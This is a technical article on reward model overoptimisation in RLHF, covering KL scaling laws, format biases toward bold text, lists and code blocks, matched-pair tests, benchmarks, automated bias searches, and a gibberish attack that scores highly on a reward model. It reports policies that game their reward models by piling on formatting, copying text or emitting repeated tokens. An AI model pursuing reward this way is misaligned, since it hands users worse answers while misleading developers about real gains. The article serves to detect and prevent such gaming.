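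Larger reward models withstood more optimization. In the reinforcement learning runs, a was about the same for every size of reward model, while b fell smoothly as size increased. The KL at the peak grows exponentially with a/b, so small changes in b have a large effect on it. Raising a/b from 2 to 2.5 multiplies that KL by 2.7.

More preference data also improved gold rewards, but only above about 2,000 comparisons, and Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect. With less data, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. Collecting new comparisons reduced the loss much more than repeating old ones. Averaged across sizes, the validation loss was 0.686 with 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes over the same 2,000, and 0.655 with 8,000 different ones.

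Policy size mattered less than one might expect. The 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

These results are a reason to be careful with fixed KL limits. Hugging Face recommends keeping KL between 0 and 10, but its example settings generate at most 32 tokens. Answers of 1,000 tokens can accumulate far more KL with the same change per token. A suitable limit also depends on the method, since reinforcement learning used much more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward. Without a KL penalty, reinforcement learning's KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so a KL curve that bends upwards doesn't by itself indicate a problem.

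### What later work confirmed and changed

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether overoptimisation occurs in DPO even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They also tested IPO and SLiC, two related methods with different loss functions. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset, and the win rate served as the gold reward.

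For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. Runs with loose KL limits did best after about a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse. IPO was less prone to this decline and showed little or none with the largest model.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but their best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fitted about as well. The rise and fall is therefore better established than the curve's exact shape. *Secrets of RLHF* also found only a weak relationship between d and the proxy reward in smaller models, where earlier work had reported a nearly straight line.

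Rafailov and colleagues found that, within a given model size, neither of the usual DPO metrics, the training loss and the share of preference pairs that the policy ranked correctly, had a clear relationship with the win rate. The smallest model relied on length much more than the larger ones, and a tight KL limit increased this reliance at every size. They suggest that a model with little capacity or a tight KL limit falls back on the simplest features. If so, it would likely rely on formatting too, though they measured only length.

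The effect of data that Gao and colleagues couldn't pin down now has a proposed formula. According to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the best achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL limit. Their argument treats answers as random draws with normally distributed quality. A limit of K nats allows only so much selection among these draws, and the comparisons carry information about only a limited number of them. Whichever limit is lower determines the gain. The useful KL therefore grows with log M, and ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more nats.

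To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter gold model label between 600 and 300,000 pairs and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Because √log M and log M fit almost equally well, the data firmly support strongly diminishing returns but give less support for the square root. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model rather than training a policy, so nobody has yet shown that the 2.3 nats figure applies to PPO.

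*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) proves that under best-of-n, the average true reward has at most one turning point as n grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. A developer who has measured a clear rise followed by a clear fall therefore does not need to look for a second peak at larger n. The proof also covers an idealised form of KL-penalised training, but not an actual PPO run, whose policy may be far from that ideal.

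### How training amplifies a format bias

Gold reward was a single number in these experiments, so they don't show which features the policies exploited. Zhang and colleagues looked at two features, bold text and lists. After they added a small number of biased pairs to a reward model's training data, it preferred the bold version in 83% of matched pairs and the list version in 80%. They then used this reward model to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had only been through supervised fine-tuning and rarely used bold.

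They compared three ways of training:

- Offline DPO: the starting model wrote five answers to each of 60,000 prompts, the reward model picked the best and the worst, and the policy trained on all these pairs at once.
- Online iterative DPO: the same procedure in three rounds of 20,000 prompts, with the latest policy writing the answers for each round.
- PPO, which scores the policy's own latest answers throughout.

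| | Answers with bold | Answers with a list | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.37% | 26.96% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.42% | 79.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.06% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.76% | 73.6% |

Iterative DPO multiplied the share of answers with bold text by about 70. Its first round, on 20,000 prompts, already produced about as much bias as offline DPO on 60,000. The evidence on PPO is strong for bold text but weak for lists, where PPO ended only two points above offline DPO.

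Sampling explains much of the difference. If the starting model uses bold in 0.37% of its answers, spread evenly over prompts, only 1.8% of prompts get a bold answer among five samples, so few of the offline pairs can teach the model that bold scores well. Once a first round has raised the share to about 4%, roughly 19% of prompts get at least one bold answer, so the second round has ten times as many chances to teach the habit.

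This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of fresh sampling. In iterative DPO, Zhang and colleagues replaced the reference model after each round, so the policy could move further from its starting point without a larger penalty. PPO also ran with a lower KL coefficient than DPO (0.01 against 0.1). These looser limits may explain some of the extra bold text. In practice, looser limits and fresh sampling often go together, so a developer who trains online should expect more amplification whichever is the cause.

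The policy's use of bold and lists can increase even without a planted bias. A separate offline experiment used Meta's chat version of the model, which already produced a lot of both. A reward model trained without any answers containing these patterns still made the policy use them more.

### Why slow habits escape the standard metrics

A developer watching the benchmarks in the table would have seen little wrong with iterative DPO. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test that adjusts for answer length, rose in every round, from 20.72% to 28.34% to 33.06%. GSM8K also improved, and HumanEval, a programming test, fell by only 0.6 points. These results would hardly have triggered the stopping rule in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*. Part of the rise in the win rate may be due to the formatting, because the judge in AlpacaEval 2 is GPT-4, which also tends to favor bold text.

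KL divergence is no better at revealing such habits, because changes in formatting add little to it. If a policy goes from using a code block in 5% of its answers to 85%, and changes nothing else, KL rises by only about 2.1 nats, well within the range of 0 to 10. A word habit adds even less. Doubling the share of answers that mention goblins from 4% to 8% adds about 0.016 nats, which would be too small to distinguish from noise. Gao and colleagues note that a small but well-targeted change can alter a policy's behaviour substantially while adding little KL.

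Entropy and length barely change either, since a pair of code fences adds only a few tokens. The reward score rises, but the developer wants it to rise, so the increase doesn't look like a problem.

Even regular measurements of the gold reward can miss the problem. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to answers unlike anything in the reward model's training data, such as pages of backticks. They expect a feature that merely accompanies good answers to act more like noise, making the gold reward rise less than the proxy reward but not fall. If a policy puts ordinary code blocks around ordinary answers, the gold reward would then level off at a disappointing value instead of peaking and falling. If the gold reward comes from a model that shares the format bias, it may not even level off.

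### Counting patterns and splitting the gain

Since the standard metrics can miss a format habit, developers should measure the formatting directly:

1. Before training, sample several hundred answers from the reference model on a fixed set of prompts. Record the share with code fences, bullets and bold marks, the number of each per answer, and the share of text made up of repeated strings.
2. Repeat the count on the same prompts at regular intervals and plot it next to the score. Keep programming prompts separate, because a code block in an answer about tax law is a much clearer warning than one in an answer about Python.
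3. Read the highest-scoring answers at each interval, along with a few random ones. TRL periodically logs sample answers with their scores, and the developer can ask for more of them.
4. When a pattern becomes more common, take answers that contain it, remove it without changing anything else, and score both versions. The average difference is the reward model's bonus for the pattern.

In a sample of 500 answers, a share of 5% has a standard error of about one percentage point, so a rise to 10% would stand out. The method works less well for rare words. A word that appears in one answer in a thousand will probably be missing from the sample, and nobody would have put a word like "goblin" on a list of patterns to count. Comparing the frequencies of all words in a much larger sample can catch some of these words.

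The bonus makes it possible to split a gain in reward into formatting and everything else. Suppose the mean score has risen by 0.80 during a run. The share of answers with a code block has gone from 5% to 85%, and scoring answers with and without the block gives a bonus of 0.85 points. The formatting then accounts for

(0.85 − 0.05) × 0.85 = 0.68

of the 0.80 points, or 85% of the gain. Only 0.12 points are left for better content, and some of that may come from other patterns the developer hasn't counted.

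The result depends heavily on the size of the bonus. With a bonus of 0.70, formatting would account for 0.56 points of the gain, and with a bonus of 1.00, for all of it. The reward model may also give a code block a larger bonus in some answers than in others, so the developer should measure the bonus on answers from the current policy and separately for each type of prompt. Adding the bonuses for several patterns can also overstate the share due to formatting, because an answer with both bold and lists may earn less than the sum of the two.

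The developer can cross-check the first method without editing any answers by adapting the length buckets that Singhal and colleagues used into two groups, answers with a block and answers without. The developer then averages the score changes within the groups, weighting each by its group's number of answers. In the example, a result near 0.12 would agree with the first method. A much lower result would suggest that answers with blocks also differ in other ways that the reward model scores more highly, such as length, and that these differences account for part of the remaining gain.

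Neither method shows whether the formatting is bad for users. If most of the prompts are requests for code, many of the new blocks may be appropriate, and the 0.68 points may reflect a real improvement. To find out, the developer can show people the same answers with and without the block and ask which version they prefer.

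## Testing a reward model for format bias

The most direct way to measure a format bias is the matched-pair test, in which a developer uses the reward model to score a few hundred answers with and without a code block and compares the scores. The test doesn't require a trained policy, so the developer can run it before reinforcement learning starts, when switching to another reward model is still easy.

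### The matched-pair test

A matched pair consists of two answers that are identical except for one feature. The test has five steps:

1. Write a detector for the feature. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) simply counts double asterisks for bold text, exclamation marks, and line breaks for paragraphs. Such counts need a check against real answers, because a double asterisk is also Python's sign for a power.
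2. Collect answers that contain the feature. Zhang and colleagues took prompts from the LMSYS Arena and had seven open models answer them. The reference model's own answers are useful too, since training will start from them.
3. Strip the feature and nothing else.
4. Check the pairs. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in Markdown (the markup behind bold text, lists and code blocks) and then copy each one as plain text without rewording it. A program confirmed that only the first version contained markup, and the researchers read 50 pairs themselves.
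5. Score both versions with the same prompt. The pattern win rate is the share of pairs in which the version with the feature scores higher, with ties counting as half.

A short program can delete bold markers or code fences without changing any other character. A friendly opening is harder to remove because the next sentence may depend on it. Researchers often use a language model for such edits, but it may also shorten the answer or fix a mistake. *RATE* (2024) corrects for these side effects by removing the feature in one rewrite and restoring it in a second. It compares the two rewrites instead of using the original, so both versions have passed through the rewriter. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, also have the rewriter produce both versions, and repeat the test with rewriters from three companies.

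The win rate measures how consistently a reward model favours a feature, but not how strongly. If bold text always added only 0.01 points, the win rate would still be 100%. Developers should also report the bonus, which is the average score gap between versions with and without the feature. To judge its size, they can compare it with the usual gap between two different answers to the same prompt. A bonus of 0.1 points is small if such answers typically differ by 2 points, and large if they differ by 0.2.

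### What existing models prefer

Zhang and colleagues built 200 pairs for each of six patterns and tested seven preference models on them. GPT-4 Turbo, used as a judge, and the pairwise model both compare two answers directly. FsfairX and OffsetBias are ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models, while ArmoRM combines scores for several qualities. Skywork-Critic writes out a verdict, and Zephyr is a DPO-trained policy whose log-probabilities serve as scores. The table gives each pattern's win rate in percent. An affirmative opening is a phrase such as "Sure".

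| | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.75 | 86.75 | 80.5 | 87.25 | 88.75 |
| ArmoRM | 98 | 50.5 | 55 | 34.5 | 27 | 28.5 |
| Pairwise model | 97 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 64.25 | 84.75 | 47.75 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25 | 88.75 | 97.25 | 77.75 | 75 | 85 |
| Zephyr | 37.5 | 50 | 26.5 | 72 | 58 | 21 |
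| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84 | 28 | 38 | 62 | 30.5 |

Six of the seven models favoured bold text, but preferences for the other patterns varied so much that a model's bias on one is a poor guide to its bias on another. ArmoRM chose the bold version in 98% of pairs but the version with a list only about half the time. FsfairX chose the version with emojis only 15% of the time. This is also a format bias, and training a policy against FsfairX could teach it to leave out emojis even when a user asks for them. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX retrained to reduce other biases, has a weaker preference for bold than FsfairX but a stronger preference for lists.

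A win rate near 50% can mean two different things. GPT-4 Turbo could declare a tie, and did so in 53% of the list pairs. In the rest it nearly always chose the list. ArmoRM never tied, so its 50.5% means that it scored the list version higher in about half of the pairs and lower in the other half. It might favour lists for some kinds of prompt and penalise them for others, which an overall average would hide. (The list column also needs some caution. The paper's own breakdown into wins, ties and losses implies 71% for GPT-4 Turbo and 82% for Zephyr.)

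Wang and colleagues found a preference of this kind in Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which at the time ranked first on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark for reward models. Of the seven formatting features they tested, the model favoured only bold text on 512 prompts from a broad mixture, but it also strongly favoured lists on 64 requests for how-to guides. This is another reason to keep different types of prompt separate.

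Numbered steps may well improve a how-to guide, so a win rate above 50% isn't always a fault. Wang and colleagues count a preference as a bias only if the reward model favours the feature and a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the answers without it. This avoids penalising useful formatting, but it fails when the judge shares the bias. If GPT-4 Turbo had been the judge, every pattern in the table would have counted as desirable.

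A format preference can also reverse a ranking. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, two answers correctly calculated the length of a building's shadow, and GPT-4 preferred the more rigorous one. After the researchers bolded parts of the other answer, GPT-4 preferred it instead.

### How many pairs are enough

With 200 pairs and no bias, the standard error of the win rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The win rate would then fall between 43% and 57% in about 95% of such tests. Win rates such as 98% or 15% are far outside this range.

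A result of 57.5% is much less certain. Zhang and colleagues found it for bold text in a reward model whose training data contained no bold, and they call the bias significant. The bold version won 115 of 200 pairs, and an unbiased model would land at least that far from 50%, in either direction, about 4% of the time. This is moderate evidence of a small bias if it was the only test planned, but weak evidence for a developer who tests many patterns, because chance alone would produce one or two deviations this large among the 42 results in the table.

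Testing more pairs is an easy way to resolve the uncertainty. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error falls to 1.6 points, so a result of 57.5% would leave little doubt that the reward model has a format bias. The extra pairs should come from new prompts, since answers to the same prompt tend to produce similar results.

### Building a test for code blocks

No one seems to have published a matched-pair test of code blocks alone. Zhang and colleagues didn't include code blocks. Sun and colleagues used some programming prompts, but they stripped all Markdown at once, so their pairs can't separate the effect of a code block from that of bold text or a heading.

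The closest evidence comes from OpenAI's *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, in which Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write rubrics, or lists of grading criteria. They rewarded it when a judge following its rubric agreed with the reward model under study. For a reward model trained on the preferences of ordinary chat users, one of the best rubrics listed "Concrete code blocks or actual lists" among the things the reward model appeared to prefer. This is a reason to test for format bias, but it doesn't measure the bias, because such rubrics reproduced only about 76% of the reward model's choices and the phrase may refer to usable code rather than to the block around it.

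A useful test needs both prompts where code is wanted and prompts where it isn't. The table lists four comparisons and the desired result of each.

| Prompts | Difference between the two versions | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for code | The code has fences, or the same code has none | Fenced version wins more than 50% |
| Tax, cooking, travel and so on | A paragraph of prose has fences, or has none | Fenced version wins far less than 50% |
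| Both groups | The answer ends with an empty code block, or doesn't | Version with the empty block wins far less than 50% |
| Both groups | The answer ends with 1, 2, 4, 8 or more empty blocks | Score falls as blocks are added |

Code needs fences because without them Markdown can lose the indentation, which changes what a Python program does. In an answer about tax law, fences only make a paragraph harder to read. A reward model that scores fenced answers higher in both groups has learned a bonus for fences that doesn't depend on the prompt, like the 0.85 points in the earlier example.

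Few answers about tax law contain a code block, so for those prompts the developer has to add fences instead of stripping them. A program can then delete the added fences and confirm that the result matches the original character for character. With 500 pairs in each group, the standard error is about 2.2 points per group and 3.2 points for the difference between them.

Comparing responses with increasing numbers of code blocks shows whether the reward model under test raises the score for each additional block or merely fails to penalise repetition. The StackLLaMA case did not settle this question.

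### Benchmarks that set style against correctness

Matched pairs keep the content the same, so they don't show whether better formatting can make up for a wrong answer. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for this. In one example, about Schrödinger's cat, a reward model gave a correct one-sentence answer a score of 4.48. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" replaced by "entanglement", which makes it wrong, and 4.66 to a longer sentence with the same error.

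The benchmark covers chat, code, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong answer, so the reward model can't just recognise the better writer. In the code set, unit tests determined which answers were correct. Every answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown. Combining three right and three wrong versions gives nine comparisons per prompt, which produce three accuracy scores:

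- Normal: both answers have the same style.
- Easy: the right answer has the more elaborate style.
- Hard: the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

In 2024, Liu and colleagues found that even state-of-the-art reward models averaged 46.6% accuracy when style favoured the wrong answer, below the 50% expected from guessing.

The Hard score reflects length bias as well as format bias. Two of its three comparisons set a concise right answer against a much longer wrong one. In the chat set, concise answers average 40 tokens and detailed ones more than 350. Only the third comparison, detailed plain text against detailed Markdown, is mainly about formatting, so a developer testing for format bias would do better to look at that result separately.

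Scores have risen since then. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) collects results for many reward models, some of which appear below. The last column roughly estimates how much style weakens each model's preference for the right answer. It assumes that the score differences between right and wrong answers follow a normal distribution, so each accuracy corresponds to an average lead for the right answer, in standard deviations. The column shows the lead under Normal minus the lead under Hard.

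| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Cost of style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 | 0.78 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 80.4 | 71.5 | 55.8 | 0.42 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 0.65 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 0.54 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 0.54 |
| The same, trained on 40 million pairs | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 0.35 |

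Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scores 31 points higher than ArmoRM on Hard, but by this estimate style lowers its score slightly more than ArmoRM's. It scores higher because it detects errors much better, as its Normal score shows. This fits the finding by Wang and colleagues that the same model still favours bold text. When two answers are equally correct, error detection can't separate them, so the formatting preference can decide the ranking. A high Hard score therefore makes it less likely that a policy will be rewarded for well-formatted mistakes, but the policy could still learn to put bold text in everything.

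RM-Bench uses answers that GPT-4o wrote and restyled. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) instead used real votes to build Arena-StyleConflict, a set of 1,000 pairs in which people preferred the answer that was shorter and had no more formatting than the other. They ran five reward models on both benchmarks and measured the percentage of pairs in which each model favored the preferred answer.

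| Reward model | RM-Bench Hard | Arena-StyleConflict |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 60.0 | 22.9 |
| InternLM2-7B | 58.3 | 50.7 |
| GRM-8B | 50.9 | 34.1 |
| GRM-3B | 48.9 | 36.2 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 44.6 | 20.3 |

The Skywork model came first on RM-Bench Hard and second to last on the Arena set, so neither benchmark can replace the other.

The low Arena scores are partly due to how the set was selected, because individual votes are noisy. If 60% of people would prefer the longer of two answers, the pair still enters the set whenever the one recorded vote goes to the shorter answer. A reward model that correctly predicts the majority then gets that pair wrong. A matching set of pairs in which people preferred the longer, more formatted answer would make the scores easier to interpret. A model that always picks the longer answer would score 0% on the first set and 100% on the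 second, while a model that judges content should do reasonably well on both.

### Searching for unknown biases

All these tests require someone to name the feature first, and researchers keep finding new biases. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five strong reward models and found that known biases, such as a preference for longer answers, had survived earlier attempts to remove them. They also found biases towards the styles of particular language models. Several methods from 2026 therefore use a language model to suggest which features to test.

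Wang and colleagues run an evolutionary search in which a language model reads sampled answers with their scores and suggests features that might explain the high scores. A rewriter turns each suggestion into matched pairs, and the search keeps the features that the reward model scores highest and the judge scores lowest. The language model then proposes variations of these features, and the cycle repeats. In a final check on new prompts, 10 of 17 candidate biases in Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge.

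The strangest bias the search found was a preference for triple spaces between words. The search started from a typo in one sampled answer and first proposed "spelling errors", which the reward model disliked. It then proposed doubled words, extra spacing, and finally triple spaces. On questions about the assistant's political opinions, triple spaces raised the reward model's score by 0.41 points on average in the search data, but the judge preferred the triple-spaced version only 3% of the time.

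Wang and colleagues also planted known biases in a reward model to see whether the first step of their search would suggest them. The step did this most reliably when the sampled answers included a fair share both with and without the relevant feature. It will therefore usually miss rare features, though later variations may still find them.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain why one answer scored higher than another. The paper checks each explanation with two edits. Adding the behaviour described in the explanation to the lower-scoring answer should raise its score, and removing that behaviour from the higher-scoring answer should lower its score. Explanations that pass both checks become the preferred examples for further training. With FsfairX as the reward model, 48% of the best explainer's explanations passed both checks, compared with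 36% for GPT-4o and 21% for an older method. Because more than half of the best explainer's explanations failed at least one check, a developer should treat them as suggestions for a matched-pair test.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) has a language model write each suspected pattern as a small program that returns true or false for any text. The programs can scan a whole dataset exactly and with little compute. A pattern counts as associated with a label only if it passes a statistical test on one part of the data and again on another. To find out whether a trained classifier uses a pattern, the method edits the pattern out and checks whether the prediction changes. On a dataset of sentence pairs, the older language model BERT relied on nine of ten such patterns, while the related RoBERTa relied on only six, although both had trained on the same data. Finding a pattern in preference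 data therefore doesn't prove that a particular reward model has learned it. On preference data from RewardBench 2, Ravuru and Srivastava ran only the search and the statistical tests, so they didn't test whether any reward model uses the patterns they found there.

### Gibberish that scores highly

Matched pairs, benchmarks and automated searches nearly always use readable answers. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested how a reward model behaves on unreadable text. They had a language model write an answer, replaced each token with another according to a fixed table, and gave the scrambled text to the reward model. They then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to raise the scrambled text's score.

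The scrambled answers averaged 43.78 points on Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, while GPT-5's answers to the same prompts averaged 17.48. All 800 scrambled answers scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. One prompt was a request for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The scrambled answer repeated programming terms such as "BrowserAnimationModule", mixed with fragments of several languages.

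High scores depend on particular token sequences, not on nonsense in general. Random tokens averaged −3.42, and the scrambled answers averaged −18.15 before training. A random spot check would almost certainly miss the high-scoring sequences that optimisation can find. Length also affects the score. In a version of the attack with a different token table, the first 1,792 tokens of the answers scored about 7 points on average, and the full 2,048 tokens scored more than 30.

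A reward model can do very well on RM-Bench and still give its highest scores to text that no benchmark contains. It is less clear whether an ordinary training run would find such text. The attack used no KL penalty, and the token table made the text unreadable from the first step, whereas a normal policy starts with readable answers. Wang and colleagues likewise note that some of their own discoveries may be too far from anything the policy writes to affect training. However, the StackLLaMA policies started with ordinary answers and ended up writing pages of backticks.

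Before training, developers can close part of this gap by scoring deliberately useless text, such as long runs of backticks, empty list items, or one bold word repeated up to the policy's maximum answer length. If any of it scores higher than the reference model's normal answers, the reward model isn't ready for use.

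## Setting the KL penalty, and what it can and cannot stop

An ordinary RLHF run usually has a KL penalty, which the gibberish attack lacked. The penalty is the developer's most direct control over how far the policy drifts from its readable starting point. The penalised objective has an exact solution, so a developer can calculate how much of a formatting habit a given coefficient allows.

### The best policy under the penalty

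Training maximises the average of r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own answers. Lambert derives the best policy in a few steps. Dividing by −β turns the problem into minimising the average of

log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) − r(x, y)/β

The last two terms together are minus the logarithm of π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). Over all possible answers, these products add up to some number Z(x) and not to 1, so we divide by Z(x) to get probabilities:

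π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is then KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Z(x) doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the optimum.

Suppose the reward model with the 0.85-point bonus is used with a reference model that puts a code block in 5% of its answers. If answers with and without a block are otherwise equal, the optimal policy's odds of including one are e^(0.85/β) times the reference model's.

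| β | Optimal share with a code block | KL divergence (nats) | Penalty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 2.96 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 79% | 1.85 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 22% | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | 11% | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The bonus came from a 70% win rate in the preference pairs, or odds of 7 to 3. At β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a code block by 7/3. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by 7/3 to the tenth power, or nearly 5,000, so a moderate preference in the data puts a code block in nearly every answer. With TRL's default of 0.05, a bonus of just 0.15 points would put a block in half of all answers.

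A policy that always used a code block would have a KL divergence of ln(1/0.05), about 3 nats, well inside the range of 0 to 10 that Hugging Face recommends. At β = 0.1, the KL penalty would be 0.30 points, less than the 0.81 points of reward gained by using the code block.

The calculation applies to each prompt separately, so the penalty limits code blocks a little more on prompts where the reference model rarely uses them. If the reference model puts a code block in only one in a thousand answers about tax law, the optimal share of those answers with a code block is still 83% at β = 0.1, but only 7% at β = 0.2.

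The table shows the optimum that training moves toward, but a short run may stop well before reaching it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) compared PPO policies with the theoretical best for a known reward and found a significant gap after 2 million sampled texts. Longer training mostly closed it.

### A habit that survived the penalty

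The same experiments include a real case similar to the code-block example. Ziegler and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model to summarise news articles, with β fixed at 0.1 and scores rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. Before training, 10.4% of the model's summaries began with the first three words of the article. After training on 60,000 human comparisons, 77.6% did, and the model copied 98% of its summary sentences whole.

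Going from 10.4% to 77.6% adds only about 1.25 nats of KL. If the policy had reached its optimum, a bonus of about 0.34 standard deviations would explain the whole change.

Copying was only partly exploitation. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries from each model and found 29 accurate after training, compared with 6 before. But they had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and they suspect that some raters checked for copying as a shortcut for judging accuracy. The raters preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time. A KL penalty of ordinary strength did little to limit copying, which the model already did in a tenth of its summaries before training.

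A coding error in the same project shows another limit of the KL penalty, which can keep the output fluent but can't guarantee that it is otherwise acceptable. The error reversed the reward, so training favoured the text that raters liked least, but it also reversed the sign of the KL penalty in a way that kept the policy close to natural language. The instructions told raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote only fluent text of that kind, even when the prompt was innocent.

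### Gibberish and repetition

The penalty works much better against text that the reference model would almost never write. When Ziegler and colleagues left it out of a run that rewarded positive sentiment, the policy continued every book excerpt shown in the paper with "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The sentiment classifier that supplied the reward rated this text 99.97% positive. Replacing the penalty with a reward for unpredictable output also produced gibberish.

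A rough calculation shows why the penalty prevents this. If the reference model gives each token of a 24-token string a probability of one in a thousand, a policy that always writes that string has a KL divergence from the reference model of 24 × 6.9, or about 166 nats. At β = 0.1, the penalty is nearly 17 points, which is more than the gibberish's average score of about 8.

Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* justifies the penalty by citing two kinds of exploit, excessive exclamation marks or emojis and patterns unrelated to natural language. By this arithmetic, the penalty is far better suited to stopping the second kind, because one extra exclamation mark or emoji, like one code block, adds little to the penalty.

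It is harder to tell whether the KL penalty will stop repeated backticks. Language models tend to continue a pattern once it is established, so a page of backticks can be much more probable than it looks. Suppose the reference model gives each of the first ten repeats a probability of one in a thousand, and each of the next 990 a probability of 99%. The whole string then has a negative log-probability of about 79 nats, most of it from the first ten tokens, compared with 6,900 nats if every token were as improbable as the first. At β = 0.05, the penalty would be about 4 points instead of 345. If the reward model's score rises with each repeat, the increase could easily exceed the penalty.

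This argument uses made-up probabilities rather than measurements, but it would explain how backticks could fill StackLLaMA's answers despite a KL penalty. A developer can test it in minutes by taking the repetitive texts used to check the reward model, running them through the reference model, and plotting each token's log-probability. If the log-probabilities climb towards zero, the KL penalty offers little protection once the repetition has started, and the reward has to penalise repetition directly.

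### Fixed and adaptive coefficients

The simplest choice is a fixed β, but Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target KL and adjusted β after each batch:

e = (KL − target)/target, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

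If the target is 6 nats and the policy is at 9, the error is 0.5, which the limit cuts to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. At that rate, β takes 35 updates to double. This slow response prevents sharp swings in β, but it also keeps the controller from stopping a sudden exploit within a few batches. Ziegler and colleagues used targets of 6 and 10 nats for continuations of 24 tokens.

An adaptive coefficient controls the total KL but not which changes in behavior produce it. Always using a code block raises the average reward by 0.81 points and adds 3.0 nats of KL, or 0.27 points per nat. Suppose a correct solution scores 1 point more than a wrong one and the reference model finds it in 1 of 100 attempts. Always giving the correct solution then raises the average reward by 0.99 points and adds 4.6 nats, or 0.21 points per nat. When total KL is limited, the code block is therefore the more efficient way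 to raise the reward.

*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts the KL coefficient β separately for each preference pair in DPO. The method combines the token scores of the policy and the reference model to estimate how policies trained with a slightly larger or smaller β would rate the pair. DPO already computes both sets of scores, so the estimate needs no extra passes through the reference model. But adjusting β doesn't correct a label that reflects formatting, so there is no obvious reason to expect the method to remove a format bias.

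### Training with no KL term

Practitioners have moved back towards simple settings. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert describes a small fixed β as the norm and says that many recipes for verifiable rewards have no KL term. The training library open-instruct, for example, uses a β of 0.05, and TRL has deleted its adaptive controller. For RLHF with a reward model, Lambert's book still lists a KL penalty against a reference model as the most popular form of regularisation in 2026.

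Developers of agents, which use tools over many turns, have gone furthest in dropping the KL penalty. According to Lambert, the GLM-5 team removed it "to accelerate RL improvement", and Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference model. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, so they set its coefficient β to zero.

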